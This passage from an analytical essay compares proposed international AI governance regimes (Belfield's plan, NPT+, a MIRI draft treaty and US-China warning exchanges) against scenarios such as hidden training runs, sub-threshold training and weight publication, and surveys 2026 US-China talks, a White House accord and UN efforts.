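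Under Belfield's plan, American regulators would respond first. They could halt the training run and stop the company from buying more chips, which should work if the government wants to enforce the rules. If the government approved of the run, the agency would have to rely on chip suppliers, which are unlikely to act against Washington. The agency would also have little leverage over a Chinese company if China had stayed outside the regime and was already cut off from the best chips.

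NPT+ might not forbid the run. The company's country belongs to the club that may have advanced AI, so the run would not spread it to a new country. The run would be a violation only if the club's norms covered how members develop AI as well as how they use it.

The MIRI draft would make the run much harder to hide. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. If the company used hidden chips instead, China could demand an explanation, and the United States would have five days to provide one. The council could then order a challenge inspection, and inspectors would have to be given access within 24 hours. If China discovered the run on day 60 and the council acted immediately, inspectors could be inside by day 66, with 24 days of training left.

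However, the council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States could veto one on its own territory, even though an inspection would be the step most likely to settle the facts. It could also veto any finding that it had broken the agreement. It could not veto China's response, because the draft allows a member with credible evidence of a dangerous project to act alone, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or air strikes. The council would review an attack, the step most likely to start a war, only afterwards.

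The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. In a council of two, the equivalent rule would let an inspection proceed unless both members objected. The United States and China might reject that because neither is likely to join a body that can overrule it, which is also why Scher and colleagues gave them vetoes.

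If the two governments only exchanged warnings, a hidden run would break a promise, but China would have to discover it through its own intelligence. China could then respond only by ending its own warnings or acting outside the agreement. Washington might also have failed to give notice because the company had not told it, so even the simplest design needs domestic laws that require developers to report large runs to their own governments.

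### Training just below the threshold

Suppose a country without frontier AI keeps every training run 10 percent below the limit, while its researchers make training three times as efficient each year. After two years, each run achieves what would have required nine times as much compute at the start.

| Design | Size of run | Equivalent after two years | Original threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
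| MIRI draft | 9 × 10²³ FLOP | 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |

Crossing Belfield's threshold triggers an assessment rather than a ban, so a country gains less by staying below it. The threshold would also rise over time, so the country could catch up with older frontier models without extra scrutiny, even models that could already help someone make a weapon. Belfield acknowledges that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for his plan.

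NPT+ would need a definition of "the most advanced AI". If the club defined it by compute, the country would gain in the same way. Under a definition based on what a model can do, inspectors would have to test the model after training, when the country already had the weights.

The MIRI draft has the strongest answer to this problem. A training run above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and members would have to submit the code and data in advance. The draft also bans the design of more efficient AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. If progress continued anyway, the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change.

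How long this could work depends on how well the research ban holds. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and 16 H100s outside any monitored facility could complete one in about a week. If training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, a run of 10²² FLOP will match one of today's 10²⁴ FLOP after

ln 100 / ln *g* years

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the unmonitored run catches up |
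|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 2-fold | 6.6 |
| 1.3-fold | 17.6 |
| 1.1-fold | 48 |

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. To keep unmonitored runs below the original limit for 20 years, the ban would have to hold progress to about 26 percent a year. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because small runs seem to benefit less from new methods than large ones do. The technical body could also lower the 10²² threshold, but it would then have to find smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues already expect those with fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find.

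The ban would also be the most intrusive part of the agreement. It would cover teaching, funding and publishing prohibited research. To enforce it, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor, but an important idea could come from someone outside that group. American courts might object. Scher and colleagues cite the US law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the government dropped a 1979 case that might have settled whether that law is constitutional.

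The exchange of warnings would not cover this case, because it binds only the United States and China.

### A company publishes its weights

In the last case, a company in a member state publishes the weights of a powerful model. No design includes a way to recall the copies, so the comparison depends on whether each design's rules would have stopped the release.

Belfield's plan includes "release gate regulation", under which independent evaluators would test a frontier model and a regulator could refuse to authorise its release or require more work first. If regulators applied this to published weights, it would be the most direct safeguard in any of the designs. But it would cover only models above the threshold, and a regulator might approve a model before anyone discovered how to misuse it. Once the weights were published, withholding chips from non-members would not help much, since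 a single server can run a large model.

NPT+ would have to forbid publishing model weights for the same reason that the NPT forbids its five nuclear-weapon states to give away bombs. Emery-Xu and colleagues favour online access, which would keep the weights private, but they argue that governments need to set up such rules before the technology spreads. Each club member would have to impose the ban on its own companies, and American companies could object on free-speech grounds, as they did to encryption controls.

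The MIRI draft has no article banning publication of a permitted model's weights. It relies on keeping new models too weak to be dangerous. Between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded its main threshold by mid-2025, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those whose weights are public. They would instead limit further training of such models to 10²³ FLOP.

That limit would prevent large improvements but do little against misuse. In the earlier example, further training on a million answers from a better model took about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, far below the level at which monitoring starts. Removing a model's guardrails can take much less compute. A group with 16 H100s could reach the 10²³ limit in about 73 days. It would legally have to report the work, but inspectors would not be monitoring its chips.

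An exchange of warnings would let the company publish the model but could give the other government some notice, which it might use to repair software that the model could attack. A few weeks' notice would help with known types of software flaw, but would help much less with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### What the United States and China have agreed

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording".

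The governments planned their next exchange for November. In a speech reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on 11 November (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had begun the dialogue and were establishing the channel. He expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the November round took place.

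The agreement is narrower than an exchange of warnings about training runs. An incident channel is used after something has gone wrong, whereas notice of a training run would come before the model existed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to both kinds of notice, promising in 1971 to report accidents that might involve a nuclear explosion and in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. The 1988 agreement did not limit the number of missiles.

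Announcing a missile launch protected the launching country, because a rival could mistake a surprise launch for an attack. A secret training run does not yet carry that danger, so neither government has the same selfish reason to announce one. That could change if each came to believe that the other might sabotage a large undisclosed project.

Even the planned US-China AI incident channel lacks rules. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted in September that the White House had not said when it would start, which incidents would count, or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger its use. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that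 shuts down a hospital.

These tests would give different results if an agent copied data from a Chinese website without damaging anything. Triolo's trigger would require a report, but Chan's probably would not. Triolo adds that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. Domestic reporting would also be needed for advance notice of training runs, so it would be useful even if the talks went no further for some time.

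Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks relations between the United States and China may now allow little more than the modest September result. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. His argument is strongest against the MIRI draft, which would require the United States to give up its lead and China to stop trying to overtake it. It is weaker against notification, which would leave both countries free to compete.

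### The White House accord and the United Nations

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

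The accord includes five of the leading American developers, which Belfield's plan would need to regulate first. An outside auditor could be a step towards the independent assessments he wants. But his plan relies on regulators who can halt a training run or refuse a release, and on chip sellers who can cut off a company that disobeys. A company that breaks the accord mainly risks its reputation. The accord also gives foreign governments no right to see the auditor's findings, so China gets no assurance about American training runs.

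The United Nations has so far concentrated on discussion and expert advice. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to assess the effects and risks of AI. It also created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel covers only non-military AI. AP reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026.

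The scientific panel could help governments agree on which capabilities are dangerous. Every design except the exchange of warnings needs that agreement before it can set a sensible limit. But the panel has no power to inspect data centres, and the Global Dialogue cannot bind anyone. The Security Council could order inspections and sanctions, but the United States or China could veto action over a training run by one of its own laboratories. The two-member council in the MIRI draft has the same weakness.
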